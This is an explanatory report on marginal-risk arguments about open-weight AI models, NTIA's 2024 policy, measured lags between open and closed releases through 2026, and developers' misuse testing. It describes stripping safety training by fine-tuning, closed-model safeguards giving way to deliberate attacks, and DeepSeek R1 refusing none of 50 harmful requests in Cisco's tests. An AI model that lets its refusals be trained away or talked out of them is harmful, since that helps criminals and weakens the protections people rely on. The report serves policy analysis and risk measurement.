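# Marginal Risk and Open-Weight AI Models: The 2024 Claims Tested Against the Releases of 2024 to 2026

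## What did the marginal-risk papers of 2023 and 2024 claim?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and other people use for many purposes. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of a closed model, such as GPT-4, keeps the weights private and gives users access only through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as Llama 2. Much of the research literature calls this an "open foundation model".

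Whether developers should publish model weights became one of the main disputes in AI policy in 2023. Critics feared that open release would give scammers, hackers and would-be bioterrorists a tool that nobody could take back. Supporters pointed to competition, privacy and independent research. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere thought the two sides were talking past each other because they lacked a common measure. They proposed marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already pose. They found little evidence of added risk for most kinds of misuse, with sexual imagery as the large exception. Developers have since published the weights of far more capable models than Llama 2, so the argument can now be tested. Doing so requires separating what the researchers found, what they assumed, and what later readers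 took them to have predicted.

The argument began with a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* by Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published on 13 December. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), a position paper released on 27 February, set out the full method. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) counts 25 authors from 16 organisations, and several of them worked for organisations that build or host open-weight models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The abstract of the July 2024 conference version reports the same findings but uses Llama 3 instead of Llama 2 as its example.

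### What changes when the weights are public

Bommasani and colleagues recognized that sorting models into open and closed is a simplification, and drew a scale with seven levels. Google DeepMind's Flamingo was at the closed end, since nobody outside the company could use it. Next came models with only a chat page (Inflection's Pi), models available through a programming interface (GPT-4), and models that customers could also fine-tune, meaning train further, through such an interface (GPT-3.5). Models with downloadable weights counted as open. These were Llama 2, BigScience's BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX, the last two of which also came with their training data and code. Kapoor and colleagues also counted a model as open if its weights were widely available, even if the developer kept the data secret and forbade some uses in the licence.

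They chose the weights because the developer's control ends there. A closed developer who spots abuse can, at least in theory, block the account or withdraw the model. An open developer can write a prohibition into the licence, and criminals can ignore it. Kapoor and colleagues break this loss of control down into five properties:

- *Broader access.* Even a release meant for a few tends to reach everyone. Meta offered the first LLaMA in March 2023 to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked quickly.
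- *Greater customizability.* Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, compress it or cut parts out of it. They can also train away its refusals.
- *Local use.* A hospital can run the model on its own machines and need not send patient data to a third party.
- *Irrevocability.* The developer can ask download sites to remove the files but cannot reach the copies that people already have.
- *Weak monitoring.* By default the developer sees nothing of what people do with the model on their own hardware or on a rented server.

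None of the five properties is absolute. Users had already removed the safety training from closed models through fine-tuning services sold by the developers. Companies that specialise in hosting open-weight models know which model a customer is running, and could watch for abuse if developers arranged it with them. The largest models take money and skill to run. The same properties also bring benefits, which Kapoor and colleagues discuss at length: cheaper innovation, more competition among the firms that build applications, more people having a say in what a model may do, and research that needs the weights. They add that some of that research needs the training data as well. Since the properties bring both benefits and dangers, listing them doesn't settle whether to release a model's weights.

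### Risk compared with what?

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or pre-existing technologies. They give the definition only in words. As a subtraction, in a notation that is not theirs, it reads:

*marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without the release)*

Here *R* is the expected harm from one misuse vector, which is one specific way of doing harm with a model, such as phishing or finding software flaws. The marginal risk then depends on the baseline, which is what the world "without the release" contains. The authors mainly use two baselines: the technology people had before, above all web search, and a closed model that does the same job behind an interface.

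Suppose a country suffers 100 successful scams a day when scammers have only web search, 130 when they have a closed model, and 135 when they have an open-weight model instead. The marginal risk of the open release is 35 scams a day compared with web search and 5 compared with the closed model. The first figure helps answer whether language models help scammers, and the second is relevant to choosing between a closed and an open release.

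When closed models are the baseline, the marginal risk of an open-weight model depends on how well closed developers guard their products. If anyone can talk a closed model out of its refusals, an open-weight model of the same ability adds little risk. Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2023 that the safeguards of closed models could not withstand deliberate attacks, and Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer. By the same logic, better safeguards on closed models would raise the marginal risk of open ones, even if the open ones stayed the same.

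Kapoor and colleagues recount a cautionary example in a blog post that accompanied the February paper. In October 2023, MIT researchers studied what a malicious user could learn from an open-weight language model about obtaining pandemic pathogens. They found the results alarming and urged policymakers to prevent the spread of model weights, but they had not checked what the same user could learn from the internet. RAND and OpenAI then made that comparison and found no significant advantage for people with a language model.

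### The December 2023 verdicts

No formal procedure existed when the brief appeared, and Bommasani and colleagues judged the misuse vectors one at a time. They mostly looked for the hardest step in doing the harm and asked whether a model helps with it. In an influence campaign, they argued, the hardest step is spreading disinformation, and writing it is comparatively easy. In a biological attack it is the laboratory work, since Wikipedia and the US National Academies already publish the information that alarmed people in model outputs. In phishing it is getting malicious software past the protections in browsers and operating systems. On cyberattacks, they thought defenders would gain from the same tools as attackers.

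The papers left open whether open-weight models added to the risk of voice-cloning scams. Real cases had occurred, but nobody knew whether cloned-voice scams worked better than the tens of thousands of ordinary scams that Americans report to the Federal Trade Commission each year. Developers of closed models offered some deterrence, because they could require a credit card and trace a recording to the account that made it.

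The exceptions were non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Bommasani and colleagues wrote that open-weight image models make both substantially easier to produce, that closed models' safeguards against them work relatively well, and that people were already using open models to produce such material.

An argument based on the hardest step of an attack holds as long as that step stays hard, and it applies only to particular models. The language models of 2023 produced text, so it was reasonable to argue that attackers lacked something other than text. A model that can coach a novice through a laboratory procedure, or carry out an intrusion itself, would affect a different step, and one would have to make the argument again.

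Bommasani and colleagues state their conclusion more cautiously in the brief than in the blog post that announced it. In the brief, they call the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited" and immediately add that this does not mean open-weight models pose no risk. In the post, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, they call the evidence for biological and cyber risks "overstated", which comes closer to dismissing the risk itself. The post still backs investment in early-warning indicators for risks that might arise later.

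Bommasani and colleagues objected to some US proposals to require a licence for models that take very large amounts of computing power to train. Such a rule, they argued, would miss the image models already being used to make NCII and CSAM, which take far less. They preferred to act at downstream "choke points", such as the platforms that spread the images or the companies that sell synthetic DNA. They also warned that making developers liable for whatever users do with a model would fall hardest on open developers, who cannot control how their models are used.

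### The six steps, with phishing as the example

The February paper turned this case-by-case judgement into a procedure. Kapoor and colleagues adapted it from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. To show that open weights add risk for some misuse vector, an analyst must complete six steps.

1. *Identify the threat.* Name the misuse, the people who would carry it out and the resources they have. For spear phishing, meaning scam emails that look personal, these might be low-skilled criminals who plan the campaign and leave the writing to a language model.
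2. *Establish the existing risk.* Phishing is an old trade. How much damage does it do without open-weight models?
3. *Establish the existing defences.* Email providers scan messages and the traffic of their senders, and operating systems warn users about dangerous downloads.
4. *Produce evidence of marginal risk.* Show that the model gets the criminals something that these defences do not already stop, and that they could not have got from a closed model or a search engine. A fluent email achieves little if the filter catches it anyway.
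5. *Judge how easily defences could adapt.* Providers might, for instance, build better filters with the help of AI.
6. *State uncertainties and assumptions.* One likely assumption is that writing the emails was the expensive part of the business.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, but the phishing example shows that the first can also change the answer. Bommasani and colleagues had written that phishing emails are dangerous because of the malware that comes with them, and that the text is usually harmless. That is true of some phishing, but an email that persuades an accountant to make a bank transfer carries no malware, and the quality of its text may matter a good deal. Two analysts who mean different things by "phishing" could work carefully through all six steps and reach opposite answers. The paper that proposed the six steps gives much the same explanation for the whole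 debate, which is that people had been analysing different parts of the problem under different assumptions without saying so.

### Seven studies, one of them complete

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps as a checklist to assess earlier studies. They picked one study for each of seven misuse vectors, requiring only that it discussed openness, and marked each step as complete, partial or absent. Six of the seven studies did not complete every step.

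The gaps differ from study to study. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing clearly identified the threat and gave examples of scams that worked, but it included little on how effective the protections in email services and operating systems are, and nothing on whether a model helps anyone get past them. Musser, writing on disinformation in the same year, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to produce and stated the assumptions behind the estimate. The study left out the cost of distribution, such as maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is likely to exceed the cost of writing. Seger and colleagues described the risk of malware in broad terms and gave no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to an actual incident. The MIT study on pathogens was the least complete. It identified the threat and partly covered existing defences,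 but did not address the other four steps. A 2019 paper on voice cloning completed two steps and partly completed the rest. Lakatos found tens of millions of visitors to websites that "undress" people in photographs, but made no comparison with closed models or Photoshop.

The only complete study, by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, was on CSAM. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and described the possible defences and the weaknesses of each.

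The only study that passed the test found added risk, which matters when people cite this survey as evidence that open weights add none. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed; it just cannot show, on its own, that open weights make society less safe. The survey is also small, with one study per vector, and the people who chose and scored the studies also wrote the checklist. Several of the studies were designed to answer a different question. The survey is decent support for the claim that nobody had yet demonstrated marginal risk in most areas. It is much weaker support for the claim that there was none to find, which the paper does not make.

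The method also favors claims about harms that have already happened. The fourth step is easy to complete for those, as it was for CSAM, and very hard to complete beforehand. Anyone warning of a rare catastrophe will probably fail it until the catastrophe happens. This doesn't make the step wrong, since a standard that accepted any plausible story would be useless for policy. But a rating of "incomplete" is less informative about biological weapons than about phishing.

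### Two worked verdicts, and what they leave out

Kapoor and colleagues then applied all six steps of their framework to two vectors and called the results preliminary. For automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software, they found that the current marginal risk of open-weight models was low, assuming, among other things, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. For digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they found that the marginal risk was already considerable, with real victims, and that plausible defences seemed difficult.

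The paper's finding of low marginal risk covers only finding software flaws, and it describes the "current" risk as of February 2024. The paper treats malware creation as a separate cyber risk that needs its own analysis, and it criticizes researchers for tending to lump such threats together.

The paper also acknowledges the limits of its framework. The framework cannot determine whether a model should be released, because it does not weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit or account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model. It covers only known risks, not "unknown unknowns". It can show that several parties, such as a model developer and a social media platform, need to act together, but it cannot make them do so. A footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems themselves take over, calling them speculative. The definition of marginal risk also limits the analysis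 to intentional misuse, which leaves out accidents.

The main text of the February paper does not predict that open-weight models would stay safe or how far they would trail closed ones. Most of its statements about the future suggest that risk could grow. Kapoor and colleagues expect more capable models to bring greater potential for misuse, and they write that marginal risk will evolve along with capabilities and defences. In the blog post, they warn explicitly that minimal marginal risk today does not rule out risk later, once the underlying assumptions change. The closest they come to a prediction of safety is an assumption behind their conclusion about cybersecurity risk, that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improve. They label it as an assumption, as the sixth step of their framework requires.

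*Science* published a further version on 11 October 2024, by the same ten authors as the brief and under the same title, *Considerations for governing open foundation models*. In the abstract, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask whether open-weight models pose distinct risks, then consider the uneven burden that regulation may place on their developers. The abstract contains no forecast of low risk and no estimate of a lag, the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level that a closed model has already reached.

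### How the framing became US policy

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a report on models with widely available weights. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, which asked for public comments and received 332. In one of them, dated 27 March 2024, Stanford HAI (2024) asked the agency to consider marginal risk and supplied the definition. A long footnote in NTIA's *Background* chapter quotes Microsoft, Mozilla, GitHub, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Meta, a large publisher of open weights, in favour of some form of marginal-risk comparison.

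The report came out on 30 July 2024. In NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), marginal risk is the organising idea, but in a stricter form than the Stanford one. A risk has to meet three conditions before the agency counts it as marginal:

- It must be greater with the weights public than with the weights closed.
- It must be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from models too small to fall under the president's order.
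- It must go beyond the risk from open-weight models that are already out.

The third condition, which compares a new model with open models already released, is new. Kapoor and colleagues had allowed for "other relevant reference points", but used two baselines, closed models and older technology. NTIA added the third because released weights cannot be recalled, so a restriction can only affect future models. Under this condition, a new model that only equals last month's open release has no marginal risk, however dangerous both may be. NTIA seems to have seen the problem, since it adds that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

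NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter states that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restrictions on weights at that time or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. NTIA's fact sheet summarizes this position as monitoring without mandated restrictions. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act if a risk crossed its threshold. Possible actions ranged from better spam filters to a ban on publishing certain weights, but a ban would be justified only if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

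This plan requires time to act, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the period between leading closed models gaining a capability and open-weight models gaining it. During that period, officials can study the capability in a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw, and decide what to do before the weights of an equally capable model are public. A government can safely wait for evidence only if the runway is long, because waiting during a short one amounts to allowing the release.

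The lag between closed and open-weight models entered the argument through NTIA and the people who submitted comments to it. In its chapter *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA wrote that open-weight models would likely match closed ones "within months or years". Some commenters were more specific. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the lag at about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, estimated that it had shrunk from about 28 months at the time of GPT-2 to eight or ten. Meta and EleutherAI thought that nobody could estimate it reliably.

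NTIA also recognized a weakness in its own plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release. Closed models were meant to provide an early warning, but that requires an agency able to test them, and NTIA conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

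### Findings, assumptions and recommendations

Much of the later disagreement about these papers comes from treating their findings, assumptions and recommendations as the same kind of statement. A correct finding about the evidence of 2023 can go out of date, and a failed assumption can invalidate a finding that depends on it. Recommendations also rest on a view about who should carry the burden of proof. For example, in a response to draft guidelines from the US AI Safety Institute, Stanford HAI scholars asked for the continued open release of models "absent evidence of marginal risk". Someone who accepts every finding in the table could still want the opposite default for the most capable models.

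| Statement | Made by | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| For most misuse vectors, existing studies do not show that open weights add risk | Bommasani and colleagues; Kapoor and colleagues | Finding |
| Open-weight models currently add little risk in automated vulnerability detection | Kapoor and colleagues | Finding (preliminary) |
| Defenders will keep better access to the best detection tools and will invest in using them | Kapoor and colleagues | Assumption |
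| The balance between attack and defence will not change dramatically as models improve | Kapoor and colleagues | Assumption |
| Open-weight image models add considerable risk of NCII, and plausible defences seem hard | Kapoor and colleagues | Finding (preliminary) |
| The safeguards of closed models do not withstand deliberate attacks | Bommasani and colleagues | Finding (from others' experiments) |
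| Laboratory work, more than information, holds back biological attackers | Bommasani and colleagues | Assumption |
| Open-weight models will probably match closed ones within months or years | NTIA | Assumption |
| Lawmakers should look to choke points downstream of the model | Bommasani and colleagues | Recommendation |
| Governments should consider further intervention once research shows significant marginal risk | Kapoor and colleagues | Recommendation |
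| Open release should continue absent evidence of marginal risk | Stanford HAI | Recommendation |
| The US government should monitor the lag and the risks, and keep the option to restrict weights | NTIA | Recommendation |

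## How far behind closed models were the open-weight releases?

NTIA's plan to wait for evidence depended on open-weight models lagging closed ones long enough for policymakers to act, but the agency's forecast of "months or years" was very imprecise. Researchers have since measured the lag many times. It fell sharply in mid-2024, and most estimates since then range from one to eight months, with no steady trend. Estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of three or four.

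### The releases

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), presented to students at Harvard, includes a timeline of the key open-weight models. Meta led the early period with LLaMA (February 2023), Llama 2 (July 2023), Llama 3 (April 2024) and Llama 3.1 (July 2024), whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

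From then on, almost every model on the timeline is Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen3 (April 2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (July 2025) and Kimi K3 (July 2026), and Z.ai's GLM series, which reached GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its only American entry after Llama 3.1 is OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025). After Lambert's lecture, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Amazon published those of Ergo on 1 December.

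### Subtracting the dates

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. Measuring it requires a scale that covers several years of models. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) rarely do, because new models soon get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the ECI, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

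In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, Kimi K2.6 has a score of 151.60. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. The best closed model up to October 2025 was GPT-5 Pro, with 150.21, which is not enough. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, has 153.45, and no earlier closed model in the table reaches 151.60. The lag is therefore:

*20 April 2026 − 18 November 2025 = 153 days, or about five months*

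The scores are too uncertain to support this much precision. Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, so GPT-5 Pro may well have been its equal. Epoch AI's own average uses a more lenient rule. It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. By that rule, the average lag between January and May 2026 was four months. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average is six months.

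The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because the best available open-weight model falls further behind every day until someone releases a better one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out. On 3 December, with no better open-weight model available, it was 93 days behind. A lag at release is therefore usually shorter than an average over all days, and the two shouldn't go on the same chart.

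### What people expected in 2024

The companies and advocacy groups that gave NTIA a figure for the current lag put it between six and 18 months. Later in 2024, TIME reported an estimate from Epoch AI, whose lead researcher on the work, Ben Cottier, said that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release.

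That figure still holds on the 2026 index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.96. The first open-weight model in the table to beat it was Llama 3.1 405B, which came out sixteen months later and scores 129.05. But the first closed model to reach Llama's score was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only 33 days before Llama.

Both calculations are correct. Closed models had gained only about three points in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so an open-weight model that passed GPT-4 was almost level with the best closed models. The 16 months measure how long one level of ability stayed closed, and the 33 days measure how close the best open-weight model then was to the leaders. Only the first is a runway in NTIA's sense, and it can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. As a forecast, the one-year estimate would have been much too long for DeepSeek's R1, which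 was released in January 2025, 34 days after OpenAI's o1, the first closed model with an equal score.

### The measured course

The table shows the lag at release, in days. The ECI column repeats the Kimi K2.6 calculation with Epoch AI's May 2026 scores. The last column has Raschka's figures, which use the Progress Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Raschka chose that index because the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions, so old and new scores are hard to compare.

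| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on the ECI | Lag on the Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 33 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 105 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 34 | 130 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 April 2025 | 133 | – |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (revised) | 25 July 2025 | 100 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 231 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 229 | – |
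| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 173 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 153 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | – | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | – | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | – | 175 |

Neither column shows a steady decline. On the ECI, the two shortest lags belong to some of the oldest releases, and the longest come from the second half of 2025. Some of the models listed were not the best open-weight model available when they were released. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored lower than the Qwen3 revision that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier, and Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best available model matters more than the latest one for assessing what a criminal can download.

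Averages over longer periods are also fairly stable. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its May 2026 estimate of four months lies inside that interval, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, so the increase is only weak evidence that the lag was growing.

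Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months using a different kind of data. METR, a research group, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If a closed model handles twelve-hour tasks, as Claude Opus 4.6 roughly does, its open-weight counterpart would handle tasks of about seven hours.

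Mozilla also found a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. These figures deserve some caution because Mozilla campaigns for open source and describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction.

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post by an AI software company, predicted that open models would catch up with closed ones on that date. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. The post's own data gave little reason to expect open models to catch up in general. Across 18 measures, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding it had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it had grown moderately.

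The lag between open-weight and closed models fell early and then fluctuated. The early gap was large. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four normalised benchmarks and gave Llama 2 a score of 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B closed most of the distance to the leading models in July 2024, and the lag has since risen and fallen with individual releases. NTIA's own estimate of "months" was right, while those who told it to expect a year or more overestimated the lag.

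### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is noise. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B implies a start date of 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. On the ECI, GPT-4o scores 0.14 points below Llama, a gap far smaller than the margin of error, so the first match becomes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the lag drops to 33 days. Any method that measures lag from the first model to reach a threshold will sometimes give very different results because of small differences in score.

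The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 differ because the indexes match it with different OpenAI models. Raschka's 130 days are counted from the release of o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1. The ECI puts o1-preview almost four points below R1, so on that index only the full o1 counts as a match. Estimates for DeepSeek-V3 vary more widely, from three and a half to ten months behind, depending on which tests are averaged. Its ECI score puts it 105 days behind. SemiAnalysis found it roughly level with GPT-4o, which was seven months old by then. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, matches it with Claude 3 Opus and puts it 9.8 months behind, the widest gap on its chart.

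The lag differs between skills. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 came first in a public contest in which developers vote blind on website code, so there was no lag in that skill. On professional knowledge work, it was well behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in a September 2026 test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and a similar lag for cyber capability. Even if the general lag is four months, the lag in the skill that worries a policymaker may be longer or shorter.

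### The case of GLM-5.2

Developers can also raise a model's benchmark score by training it on material that resembles the test, without making it much more useful. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and suggests that the developers of these models may work harder to raise scores on public ones. If so, indexes built mainly from public tests make the lag look shorter than it is.

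The best single illustration is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment on 8 July. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. It switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

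| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing reported software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 is close to the American models on the public maths and science tests but far behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Training for the test may not explain all of this difference, because the maths scores are so near 100 that they could not show a gap. The two software tests make a better comparison. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about six points on the public one and 36 on the private one. But the two tests set different kinds of work, and rewriting a whole program may be harder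 for weaker models. The result is consistent with Epoch AI's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier in December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 and estimates a lag of 3.4 months. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's own software test put it well below even the older Opus 4.6. As one might expect, the developer's estimate of the lag is the shortest of the three, and CAISI's is the longest. CAISI's estimate seems the safest guide for questions of misuse because it includes PortBench, a private test that nobody could have trained on, although one evaluator's choice of tests can also skew an average.

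### Months, points and unreleased models

A month of lag represents a larger difference in ability when the closed frontier is advancing faster. The frontier rose by about 0.2 ECI points a month between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024, then by more than two points a month between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 that December. The lag of Llama 3.1 405B also looks so short partly because the model arrived at the end of a slow stretch. Epoch AI therefore reports the gap in both months and ECI points. The average gap was 7 points in the October 2025 estimate and 8 points in early 2026, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Mozilla put it at five points on 1 September 2026, a few weeks after Kimi K3 came out, and remarked that the gap "resets every release cycle".

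All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that laboratories may have had stronger models earlier. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it to customers until 16 April 2025. The revised Qwen3 of July 2025 was 100 days behind o3's release but 217 days behind its announcement. The second figure assumes that the December version was already as good as the one customers got, which may not be quite true. Still, the first laboratory to reach a capability has known about it for longer than the published lag suggests, and laboratories usually don't disclose how much longer.

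### What a few months meant for policy

NTIA published its report nine months after the president's order, longer than any lag in the table of releases. If a closed model had shown an alarming new ability on the day of the order, an open-weight model that matched it could easily have been released before NTIA published its advice on how to respond.

Even a short gap between a closed model's release and that of its open-weight equal is useful for work that an agency has prepared in advance. CAISI needed 22 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, and a team that can do this for an open-weight model can do it for a closed one several months before its open-weight equal appears. That would leave time to warn likely targets and fix the most urgent weaknesses, but passing a law or equipping every hospital or water company with better defences takes longer. The gap is also unpredictable. On the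 ECI it was 34 days for R1 and 231 for gpt-oss-120b, and nobody knows on the day a closed model comes out how long the next gap will be, so a government that needs six months to respond should expect to be late fairly often.

Two things somewhat lengthen the time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. If laboratories show officials their models before release, the government learns of new capabilities earlier, and the o3 example suggests the gain could be months. The best open-weight models also need expensive servers, so an individual at home may wait longer than a well-funded group. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier "within a year or less". This extra delay does not apply to criminals who rent servers or to states, which have their own.

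NTIA imagined using the lag between closed and open-weight models to decide whether to restrict a release. That would work for Llama or gpt-oss, whose developers are subject to US law, but it would not stop Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai from publishing weights in China. Models from these three companies make up most of Lambert's recent timeline, and for them the lag can only be used to prepare defences.

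A stable lag of a few months is not reassuring in itself, because open-weight models still reach every level of ability that closed models reach, dangerous or not, a few months later. Llama 2, the usual example in the first marginal-risk papers, has an ECI score of 113. Kimi K2.6 scores almost 152, higher than GPT-5, and was still five months behind closed models.

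## Did developers measure marginal risk before releasing weights?

Kapoor and colleagues asked for evidence of added risk, measured against a baseline. Developers can collect this evidence more easily than anyone else because they have the model before the public does and can still keep the weights private. They differ widely in what they have published. Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 helped people plan attacks. DeepSeek and Alibaba published no comparable test when they released R1 and Qwen3. OpenAI went furthest, training a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and comparing it with other models. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of extra safety testing in August 2026 but reported no results from those tests in its model card.

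### Llama 3.1: people with and without the model

An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with a model than other people do without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, describes two such studies.

For the cyber study, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from inside the company, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each volunteer first attempted a simulated attack using only the internet, then a different attack of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices got significantly further with the model.

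To test the risk from chemical and biological weapons, Meta gave teams of two six hours to plan a fictional attack, from obtaining the agent to delivering it. Some teams had no formal training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used the internet. The other teams also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and consult hundreds of scientific papers. Specialists then graded the plans on criteria such as accuracy, detail and chance of success. Meta again found no significant uplift, either overall or for chemical and biological scenarios separately, and judged that releasing the model was low risk.

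Both studies used the internet as the baseline, a comparison the 2023 MIT pathogen study had left out. The result also applies to comparisons with closed models, because someone with a closed model has the internet too. An open-weight model that adds nothing to the internet can hardly add much to the internet and GPT-4o together.

The strength of this evidence is harder to judge. Meta did not report the number of teams in the weapons study or their scores, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the study might have missed. In the cyber study, everyone made the unaided attempt first. Practice should have helped them on the second attempt, which makes the lack of improvement a little more convincing, but a harder second challenge could have hidden some help from the model. People who write a good plan may also be unable to carry it out, which is why outside researchers later tested novices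 in real laboratories.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba: release first

DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 with a paper that reported scores in maths, coding and general knowledge. The paper mentioned safety training in passing and described no test of biological or cyber misuse. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes no such test. Alibaba had compared how often its earlier Qwen2 and GPT-4 gave harmful answers about crime, fraud, pornography and private data, but that kind of test doesn't measure what a criminal gains from the answers.

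Outsiders tested R1 within weeks. Cisco, the networking company, reported that R1 refused none of 50 harmful requests. In a podcast interview that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described testing whether models would give information relevant to biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said R1 did worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested, because nothing blocked its answers. He did not think R1 was dangerous yet, but thought later models might be.

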